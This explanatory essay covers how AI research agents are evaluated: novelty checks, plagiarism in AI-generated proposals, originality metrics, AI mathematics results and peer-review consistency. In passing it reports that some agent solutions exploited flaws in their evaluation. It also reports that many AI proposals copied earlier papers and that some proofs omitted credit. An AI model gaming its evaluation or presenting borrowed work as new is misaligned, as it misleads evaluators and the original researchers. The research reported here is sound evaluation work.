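When a study can't be scored automatically, evaluators can give many agents the same dataset and compare their conclusions. The conflicting conclusions in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reflected personas the researchers had assigned to the agents, but identical agents can also diverge by chance.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 144 runs in which Codex or Claude Code worked with data from 28 sessions of an online word game. Players formed words and shared letters with their neighbours in a network. In some runs the agent had to predict each player's next action, and in others it had to build a simulator of the whole game. The researchers also varied the reasoning effort, the measure of success and the amount of training data. Four of the runs produced simulators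 that failed a basic validity check.

He and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They can average over many runs to estimate, for example, whether more reasoning effort helps, but they can't measure how much one configuration's results would vary if it were repeated. If two agents chose different models of the players' behaviour, it would be unclear whether the settings or chance caused the difference. The researchers leave repeated runs to future work.

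## Checking whether an idea has been published before

Repeating an agent's work can show that a result is stable, but not that it is new. One earlier paper with the same result refutes a claim of novelty, but a search that finds no such paper doesn't prove the claim, because it may have used the wrong words, stopped too soon or missed a journal that the database doesn't cover. Calling an idea novel therefore means only that a particular search found no earlier paper on the date it was run.

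In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a Harvard statistician on leave at OpenAI, posted results that seemed to show GPT-5 helping to solve open problems from Thomas Bloom's Erdős website. Kevin Weil of OpenAI then announced that the model had "solved 10 open Paul Erdős problems" and made significant progress on 11 more, according to Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found "solutions for ten previously unsolved problems"*. But GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in print. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper that solved the problem.

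GPT-5 was useful because it found papers that a specialist had missed. The error was to treat one person's unsuccessful search as proof that the literature contained no solution. Over the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 of the problems to "solved", mostly by finding earlier solutions. The label "open" is therefore better evidence that a problem has no published solution than it was in 2025. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, relies on that label for its test of 68 problems, which Bloom picked from the 652 still listed as open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.

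An evaluator also has to decide what counts as the same idea. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for Problem 281 may have drawn on earlier proofs, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao judged it "rather different" from them. Whether the idea has been published could therefore depend on whether the evaluator searches for the theorem or the argument.

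Literature searches also miss unpublished work, as in the dispute over who first found the ART system in phages. To test AI systems, the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected small findings that other physicists had made but never published (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

### The automated search

Most AI scientist systems check an idea against earlier work before spending computing time on it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a typical check, designed by Chenglei Si and colleagues:

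1. A language model reads the proposal and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. It uses the results to write the next query, and stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten. If any of them is substantially the same, the system discards the proposal.

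A novelty check can wrongly pass an idea that has already been published, which wastes the experiments that follow and leaves the original researchers without credit. It can also wrongly reject a new idea, an error that is harder to notice because the system never runs the experiment.

### Experts looking for copies

Si and colleagues' check discarded only about 1% of the proposals it examined. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that it missed many copied proposals, so they asked 13 experts in natural language processing to look for copying in 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated with Si and colleagues' method, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate novelty, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to assume that each document was a copy and to search for the source.

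A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that the document had borrowed a significant part of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism. They wrote to the source paper's authors whenever an expert gave one of these scores, and adjusted the score based on the reply. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for another six, and counting these would raise the share to 36%.

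One of the published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". This was a renamed "weighted adjacency matrix" from a 2023 paper, and the rest of the method matched too. The 2023 paper's authors agreed. Experts in Si and colleagues' own study missed the match, probably because they were judging the idea's merits rather than looking for its source.

The experts were told to expect copying, which may have made them see too much of it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time, so they may also have missed sources. With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% figure runs from about 13% to 38%. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether AI copies more than people do. When a proposal matches an earlier paper, the model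 might have reworded that paper from its training data or arrived at the same method independently, but the idea isn't new in either case.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested the automated checks on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately copied from known papers:

| What the model had to work with | Copies caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
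| A Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the copy when given the right paper, so the main weakness was the search. If they recognise about 89% of the sources they retrieve, the search must have found the source for roughly 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature-search system OpenScholar detected no copying in a sample of 36 proposals.

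Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. An evaluator also needs ideas known to be new, to measure how often a check rejects them.

### Testing for both errors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built a test that includes both. It has 1,060 proposals in four sets. Each comes with a pool of earlier papers, which takes the place of an open search:

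| Set | Proposals | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | Reject if the source is in the pool, pass if it isn't |
| Later-realised ideas | 400 | Pass |
| Papers with a disputed claim | 160 | Identify the earlier paper behind that claim |
| Hybrids of a new idea and an old one | 100 | Pass, and identify the source of the old idea |

The disguised papers started as 100 papers chosen for special attention at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. All of them first appeared after March 2026. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a training cutoff of January 2026, so it could not have memorised them. Sonnet also rewrote each paper as a proposal at four levels of disguise:

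1. It changed the voice from a finished paper to a plan.
2. It paraphrased the text.
3. It gave the work a different motivation, reordered the contributions and removed the method's name.
4. It restructured the work from a different theoretical starting point and made the numbers less specific.

At most 2% of a disguise's six-word sequences could appear in the original paper, so simple text matching could not detect it. The pool held the original and up to 19 similar papers. Liu and colleagues dropped five papers for which they had found no similar work, leaving 380 disguises.

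Showing that an idea is new is harder, and Liu and colleagues used hindsight to do it. They took 30 papers from NeurIPS, a conference held in late 2025, each cited by at least 50 papers after March 2026. Sonnet generated 100 ideas from each paper's abstract. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then compared every idea with the most similar papers from before and after the cutoff. An idea qualified if none of its contributions appeared in the earlier papers and at least one appeared in the later ones. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 qualified, and the researchers used 400.

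If researchers later published an idea, it was probably new at the time and worth pursuing. This is better evidence than a model's opinion of the idea. But Opus compared each idea with only the eight nearest earlier papers, so it could have missed a precedent, and so could the researchers who later published the idea. The method also leaves out new ideas that nobody has taken up, which may include the most unusual ones.

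### Seven existing checks

Liu and colleagues ran seven existing checks on these proposals. Six used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and the seventh, AutoResearchClaw's, compared wording without a language model.

| Check | Disguises caught (of 380) | Disguises rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
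| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Si and colleagues' check rejected nearly everything. This gave it a perfect score in the first column of numbers, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals when the paper they came from was no longer in the pool. Only CoI-Agent caught most of the copies without rejecting many new ideas. The results for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and The AI Scientist-v2 are less certain because these systems don't give a clear pass or fail, so Liu and colleagues had to set the rule themselves. ScholarEval's zero may be due more to that rule than to the system's comparisons.

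Gupta and Pruthi reported that Si and colleagues' check discarded about 1% of proposals, but here it rejected 96% of ideas that were probably new. The two settings differed in the judge model, the ideas, and the papers available for comparison, and any of these could explain the difference. An error rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to how the same check will perform with a newer model or another database.

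### Scoring one claim at a time

A proposal usually mixes old and new contributions, and a single verdict on the whole can't separate them. Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, works on individual claims:

1. A small language model extracts between one and four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result.
2. The program finds the most similar claims of the same type in the pool, taking at most one from each paper. It usually retrieves between ten and 40.
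3. The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The program converts these ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. The program combines the ratings into a coverage score for each claim, and then into a novelty score for the proposal.
5. A stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their matches and the ratings. It passes or rejects the proposal, and if it rejects, it names the earlier paper.

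To calculate coverage, the program sorts the ratings from highest to lowest, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + ½e₂ + ¼e₃ + …) ÷ (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

novelty = 1 − coverage

Suppose a proposal claims that training a network on its hardest examples first halves the training time, and the pool contains three related claims. One paper reports exactly this (1), another reports a smaller saving with a different ordering (0.5), and a third shares only the topic (0.25). Then:

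coverage = (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ÷ 1.75 = 0.75

Averaging gives the claim a novelty of 0.25, although the first paper alone shows that it isn't new. More matches can make this worse. If one paper covered a claim fully and nine others were unrelated, coverage would be only about 0.5, so the claim would look half new.

The proposal's score is a weighted average of its claims' scores. Problems have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1. If the claim about training is a method, and the proposal's only other claim is a problem with a novelty of 0.75, the overall novelty is (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) ÷ 0.6 = 0.58. Liu and colleagues chose these weights for AI research, and other fields would probably need different ones.

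The final judge can correct for the averaging because it sees each match separately. Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of ClaimNov contributes:

| Version of ClaimNov | Disguises caught (of 380) | Disguises rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| Judge reads similar abstracts instead of claims | 373 | 57 | 11.8% |
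| Scores only, no final judge | 349 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Reject if any central claim is already covered | 380 | 197 | 56.8% |

The complete version caught 97% of the disguised papers and identified the right source for all but one of these. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the later-realised ideas. The scores alone did surprisingly well despite the averaging. The strictest version checked every central claim and treated a single earlier paper as enough to refute its novelty. It rejected more than half of the later-realised ideas, because most good research builds on earlier work.

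ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is less clear than it appears from the totals. The 380 disguises come from 95 papers and the 400 later-realised ideas from 26, so the results within each group aren't independent. After allowing for this, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two checks on these sets. ClaimNov did better on the hybrids, passing 91 of 100 compared with CoI-Agent's 76.

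### What the 97% leaves out

ClaimNov caught 97% of copies when the source was always in the pool, so that figure measures how well it recognises a source, not whether it can find one. If the search found the source 58% to 77% of the time, as Gupta and Pruthi's figures imply, the same check would catch only about 56% to 75% of copies. Current models may search better than those of 2024, but this test can't show by how much.

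Models also made most of the test data. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, verified the harder ones, generated the new ideas and then served as the judge, so it may have recognised its own rewording unusually easily. The later-realised ideas may also favour ClaimNov, because Opus selected them by splitting each idea into contributions and comparing these with similar papers, which is close to what ClaimNov does. The disguises with their sources removed didn't go through that selection. On those, ClaimNov's false-alarm rate was 4.7%, about three times its rate on the later-realised ideas but still lower than CoI-Agent's 8.2%.

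A deliberate disguise may be easier to catch than an accidental repeat. Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on generated ideas that a labelling model had matched to an earlier paper, and it rejected only 18% of them. The version that read abstracts rejected 55%. The researchers consider these labels less reliable than the disguises, so some of the ideas may have been new. But these ideas are closer to what an AI scientist produces than a reworded conference paper is, so the gap between 18% and 97% is a good reason not to expect 97% in practice.

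### Credit for earlier work

Passing a partly new proposal is fair only if the system also identifies the old part. ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for just 25 of the 100 hybrids, while an ordinary keyword search using the whole proposal did so for 74. ClaimNov often missed the paper because it had failed to extract the borrowed contribution as a separate claim. It also did worse than a simpler method on the disputed claims, which came from conference reviews in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that already made the claim. ClaimNov put that paper first for 21% of proposals, and a simple comparison of the texts' embeddings did so for 37%.

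A major new result can have the same problem. OpenAI submitted an AI proof that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically in four dimensions. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that a committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, had accepted the Lean version by November 12, 2026, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

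The committee gave its fuller assessment on November 25. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited".

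Because of that finding, readers can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the construction was new, though the finding doesn't make the theorem false or old. The committee's statement doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't name the uncredited work either. Other mathematicians couldn't look for missing credit themselves until the committee released the remaining material that day.

Evaluators can grade whether a solution credits earlier work separately from whether it is correct. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October and had 30 experts mark the anonymised solutions for correctness, exposition and attribution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a harness that combines Astra with other models, solved nine and cited earlier work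 adequately in seven. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

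## Measuring how original and useful a result is

Evaluators can use a literature search to pass or reject an idea, but not to measure how original it is. An idea that changes a single setting in a known method might pass, and so might one that starts a new line of research. To tell such ideas apart, evaluators need a scale of originality. They also need a separate measure of usefulness, because unusual ideas are easy to produce and most of them don't work.

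### Reference lists, text distance and expert ratings

One way to measure a paper's originality is to look for unusual combinations in its reference list. For each pair of journals that the paper cites, a program counts how often other papers cite the same two together. It then shuffles the citations many times to see how often the pair would occur by chance:

z = (actual count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

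If a pair occurs 20 times, and the shuffled data average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, z is −3 and the combination is unusual. The score is easy to calculate, but it describes a paper's references rather than its idea. A proof with a new construction may cite only standard papers, and an agent could improve its score by citing something irrelevant.

Another approach converts texts into embeddings and measures how far a new text is from the closest earlier one:

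novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier text

One way to score a text's novelty is to subtract its similarity to its closest match from 1, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a novelty of 0.1. An old method under a new name can look original by this measure. Experts can recognize the method despite the new wording, but they are expensive and often disagree.

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared automatic measures of originality with human ratings. Three trained annotators read 300 attempts by agents at machine-learning competitions and rated how much each differed from the agent's earlier attempts, from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with an attempt's distance from the closest earlier attempt, and 0.50 with its average distance from all earlier attempts. GPT-5's ratings on the same scale had the highest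 correlation, 0.73. But judging whether an attempt differs from a few earlier ones is much easier than judging whether it is new to a whole field.

### New to the agent or new to the field

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called these two kinds of novelty psychological and historical. An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person or system that has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. An agent that switches from using one model to averaging several has done something new for itself, although every experienced competitor knows the technique. Bhushan and colleagues compare an attempt only with earlier attempts in the same run, so even a method the model learned in training can count as psychologically new.

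To measure historical novelty, they compared the agents' programs with between 877 and 3,747 public solutions to each of ten competitions. A program found the closest human solutions, and GPT-5 rated the difference from 0 to 4. The agents ran in AIDE, a harness that searches through variants of a program:

| Source of the solutions | Average historical novelty |
|---|---|
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |
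| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 |
| Gold-medal human solutions | 0.74 |
| Silver-medal human solutions | 0.52 |
| Bronze-medal human solutions | 0.29 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 21% of its runs performed well enough to earn any medal. The most novel solutions in the table were written for the wrong problem. Bhushan and colleagues included these as a control, to show that GPT-5's solutions were not just different at random. Novelty is a poor target by itself, because a solution can score highly on it without addressing the problem.

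The comparison with people is less favourable to GPT-5 than it looks. People wrote the medal-level solutions after each competition closed, when they could study everyone else's work, so the solutions naturally resemble it. They don't show how original the competitors were during the contest.

Within a run, changes in novelty were almost uncorrelated with changes in performance. In one run on classifying cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score of 4 by its fourth attempt. It then kept refining that approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row.

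### Performance gain and distance from known methods

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score each submission on two quantities. Performance gain, G, compares it with the best known method. Novelty, N, is its distance from the most similar known method:

G = submission's score − best known score

N = C × smallest distance to any known method

C is 1 if the submission runs and obeys the task's rules, and 0 otherwise, so a program that crashes gets no credit for novelty. To measure the distance between two methods, GPT-5 compares their summaries on six aspects and rates each aspect from 0 to 4. The average is then rescaled to a 0–100 scale.

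Suppose the best known method scores 80:

| Submission | Score | G | N | Zhang and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known method, carefully tuned | 84 | +4 | 5 | Performance innovation |
| A different method that does equally well | 80 | 0 | 70 | Conceptual innovation |
| A different method that does badly | 30 | −50 | 75 | Unsuccessful exploration |
| A different method that does better | 86 | +6 | 65 | Breakthrough innovation |

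Ranking by N alone would put the failed method first. Ranking by G alone would put the tuned method above the equally good alternative, which might have more room for improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested three harnesses, all running DeepSeek-v3.1, on ten tasks, with up to 12 hours per run. No agent beat the best human solution on any task. The highest novelty score, 83, went to a program for classifying images of cells that scored about 0.1, compared with 99.8 for the best human solution. When the researchers told AIDE to be innovative, its performance fell on all three tasks they tried. Novelty rose on two but fell from 71 to 50 on the third.

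The novelty score depends on which methods the evaluators have collected. InnoGym has between one and seven for each task, and adding another can lower a submission's score but never raise it. GPT-5's distance ratings are also rough. On eight test cases that people also rated, GPT-5's average for programs with different algorithms was close to theirs (15.6 and 16.7), but on one case GPT-5 gave 54 and people gave 29.

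### The same ideas before and after execution

A research proposal can't be scored on performance until someone carries it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study by Chenglei Si's team at Stanford, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas.

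For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

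| Measure | Experts' ideas before | Experts' ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, those final differences were not significant. The studies are therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

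The fall in novelty is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether someone has already published the idea. A stricter standard in the second round would also have lowered the experts' scores, which hardly moved. Perhaps the AI proposals sounded more original than their methods were, and reviewers could see this once they had the code and results. One of the first study's published examples turned out to be a renamed method from an earlier paper. The first round of ratings was also noisy. Its reviewers agreed only 56.1% of the time, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning behind published studies.

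The researchers who carried out the ideas may have altered them in ways that spoiled good AI ideas or rescued poor human ones. To limit this, Si and colleagues allowed changes to details such as datasets, but not to the core method, and checked every proposed change. They cancelled one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent part of the method. Reviewers rated how faithful the finished projects were to the original ideas, giving 6.5 out of 10 for experts' ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the changes explain only a small fraction of the gap.

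The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. That might have hurt the results, or unpromising projects might just have finished sooner. The ideas also came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents.

### Scoring ideas against later papers

Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried a cheaper test, which checks whether researchers later published something similar:

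1. A language model generates ideas using only papers published before June 2023.
2. A program compares each idea with 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. It keeps up to 20 matches with a similarity of at least 0.96.
3. Each matching paper gets an impact score, and the idea receives the highest of them. An idea with no match gets zero.

The impact score is:

impact = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

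Here c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference. A paper from a leading conference with c = 0.1 would score 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46.

Jiang generated 100 ideas with a system that searched the earlier literature and 100 without a search. An AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. But 81% of the ideas generated with a search matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others, and their average impact score was 0.297, compared with 0.119. Among the ideas generated with a search, those the judge considered more novel tended to have lower impact scores, with a correlation of −0.29.

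Jiang concludes that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound new. The correlation could equally reflect the test's bias against truly unusual ideas. Jiang acknowledges this bias and considers it acceptable in a test of whether ideas anticipate real research.

A more serious problem with the test is that the language model, Llama 3.3, had training data up to December 2023, so it may have already seen papers from the first six months of the supposed future. Jiang calls this overlap a safety margin, but it makes the test less reliable. Jiang's leading example of a successful match, a method for guiding image generators called IP-Adapter, appeared in August 2023, during those six months. Both systems used the same model, so the overlap doesn't by itself explain the difference between their results, but it undermines the claim that either predicted anything.

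Citations also affect the score less than the formula suggests. The searching system's median score was 0.403, which is what a conference paper with almost no citations on the rescaled measure would get. A few very highly cited papers push c close to zero for nearly all the others, so for most ideas the test measures only whether a similar paper got into a major conference.

### How often machine-learning agents find new methods

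Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measure novelty by breaking methods into parts instead of relying on a single AI rating. For six machine-learning tasks, they collected 327 entries describing human methods and listed the main modules, such as the type of network, and the choices people had made for each. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. A method that copies a human design except for one module has a distance of 1 from that design, and an auditor can see which module changed.

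The researchers tested six agents on every task, with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 combinations. Each had up to 24 hours on one graphics card. The agent matched or beat the best human result in ten combinations, but eight of those were on a single task, classifying emotions in text. Of the methods the agents produced, 45.3% matched a human design in every module and another 28.4% differed in only one. Only 3.2% did not fit the list of modules at all, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task.

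The remaining 96.8% may be more original than the figure implies, because a method could be partly new and still count as inside the human design space. If an agent made a new choice for an existing module, Yang and colleagues added that choice to the list. The human methods are all inside the space by construction, so they can't show how often human researchers go beyond earlier work. A fairer baseline would map each human paper using only the papers that preceded it.

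*Beyond Final Scores* found even less novelty. Seven models each attempted 36 optimisation tasks three times, with two to 12 hours per run. The researchers kept each model's best solution to each task, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the resulting 252 solutions into eight categories. The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), combined known techniques. Only three solutions (1.2%) were still considered novel after people checked the model's candidates. Another 16 exploited flaws in the evaluation.

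One of the three, by Kimi-K2.7-Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and warping the previous frame to match. Like the other two, it used familiar components in a way that did not follow from standard approaches to the task. All three came from open-weight models rather than the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The true share could be somewhat higher than 1.2%. People checked only the solutions that Opus had labelled novel, so they could remove false positives but not find novel solutions it had missed. Keeping only the best score from each set of three also discards original methods that performed slightly worse than a conventional one.

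These results don't necessarily conflict with GPT-5's lead over gold medallists, since GPT-5 averaged only 1.42 on a scale that goes up to 4. An agent's entry can differ from the usual competition entries more than a medallist's does and still mostly recombine known techniques.

### Why mathematics looks different

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 open mathematics problems most often mentioned in papers as resolved in the six months to December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The solutions came from AI systems or from people who relied heavily on them. In November, for instance, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

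Better models probably explain part of the contrast. *Beyond Final Scores* tested models available in June and July 2026, while OpenAI's October proofs came from an unreleased model. But the strongest models in *Beyond Final Scores* did not produce the novel solutions, so more capable models don't automatically produce more original methods.

Computing power explains less than it might seem to. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI put the total cost of an earlier set of ten results at about $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In *Beyond Final Scores*, the average cost of a run ranged from $4 to $90, depending on the model. Counting failures widens the gap, because OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000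 problems and solved 372, some only in special cases. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost about 11 times the estimate.

A reliable check also helps, since an agent can discard failed proofs and keep searching. But the machine-learning tasks had automatic scores too, and agents mostly used them to tune and combine known techniques. The difficulty of passing the check without a new idea matters more. Combining known techniques will often raise a benchmark score, but it is less likely to solve a famous problem, because specialists have usually tried every standard technique they could think of.

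The two fields also define novelty differently. A solution to an open problem counts as new whatever method it uses, while the machine-learning studies assess whether the method itself is new. The mathematician Roman Sauer described OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems as "deeply creative", though he explains in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that both used a trick from his own earlier work. A count of familiar modules might have classed them as recombination. Other proofs would count as new in method too, such as the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, whose central construction is unfamiliar.

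Applying the mathematicians' definition of success to machine learning narrows the gap. If any result that equals or beats the human record counts, the agents in *When AI Designs AI* succeeded in 14% of combinations, while OpenAI's model succeeded on 9% of the problems it attempted. The tasks differ too much to show which field is easier, but the comparison does show how much the definition matters. The definition and the difficulty of succeeding without a new idea seem to explain more of the contrast than computing power does. Evaluators could test this by having mathematicians grade the methods in a random sample of the proofs, and by giving one model both kinds of task with the same budget.

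The count of 32 also has limits as a measure of progress. Some of the problems may already have been solved in overlooked work, as many Erdős problems had been, but this is less likely for problems that so many specialists follow. The number of papers that mention a problem is only a rough guide to its importance, so Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes open problems that mathematicians have sorted into levels of significance.

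Neither method measures what people do with a solution afterwards. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them. Citations can't yet show whether he is right. If other AI systems build on the proofs first, a count of later papers may not show whether any person has understood them.

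## How reliable human and AI reviewers are

Most of the originality ratings in the previous section came from experts or AI judges. How much to trust an AI judge depends partly on how consistent human reviewers are, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has measured twice.

### Two committees reading the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave about 10% of the submissions to two committees, which reviewed them independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

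| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22 of those acceptances, so a new committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. Two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun. The committees agreed least on which papers were best. The first picked 29 for a talk or a special mention and the second picked 25, with only three in common.

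The organisers then asked the people who had handled the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the replies, they said the paper was borderline. But sometimes the committees disagreed because one had missed a serious problem with accuracy or novelty that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

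### Agreement beyond chance

The 2014 committees agreed on 74% of papers, but that overstates how much their judgements had in common. Both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had decided at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each reviewer gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers also use kappa to compare AI judges with people, as in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that control robots respond to risks.

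Committee 1 accepted 26% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 27%. By chance, both would accept 0.26 × 0.27 = 7% and both would reject 0.74 × 0.73 = 54%, so pₑ is 0.61. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.33. The 2021 figures give 0.34. A reviewer who rejected every paper would also have agreed with Committee 1 on 74% of them, but with a kappa of zero.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting each paper's references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. AI judges built on the same model could agree for similarly poor reasons. Even if the two AI judges in *Into the Unknown* had agreed on every paper, both could have been wrong.

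### What an acceptance shows

Only one of the three workshop papers that The AI Scientist-v2's makers submitted scored above the acceptance threshold. In 2025, Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, had a paper accepted to the main programme, rather than a workshop, of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. These results show that an agent can produce a paper that some reviewers consider good enough to accept. Sayash Kapoor, who helped run the shadow evaluations, considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially for AI research, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026).

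In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, which suggests how much luck can contribute. Someone who submitted three such papers would have a 38% chance (1 − 0.851³) of at least one acceptance, and someone who submitted ten would have an 80% chance. These chances would be higher at workshops, which usually accept a larger share of papers than the main conference.

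To interpret an acceptance, readers need to know how many papers the team submitted and how many it discarded first. They can't estimate a success rate from an announcement that mentions only the accepted paper. The AI Scientist-v2's makers disclosed all three submissions, but they also chose what to submit. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* quotes them as saying they "selected the most promising complete output".

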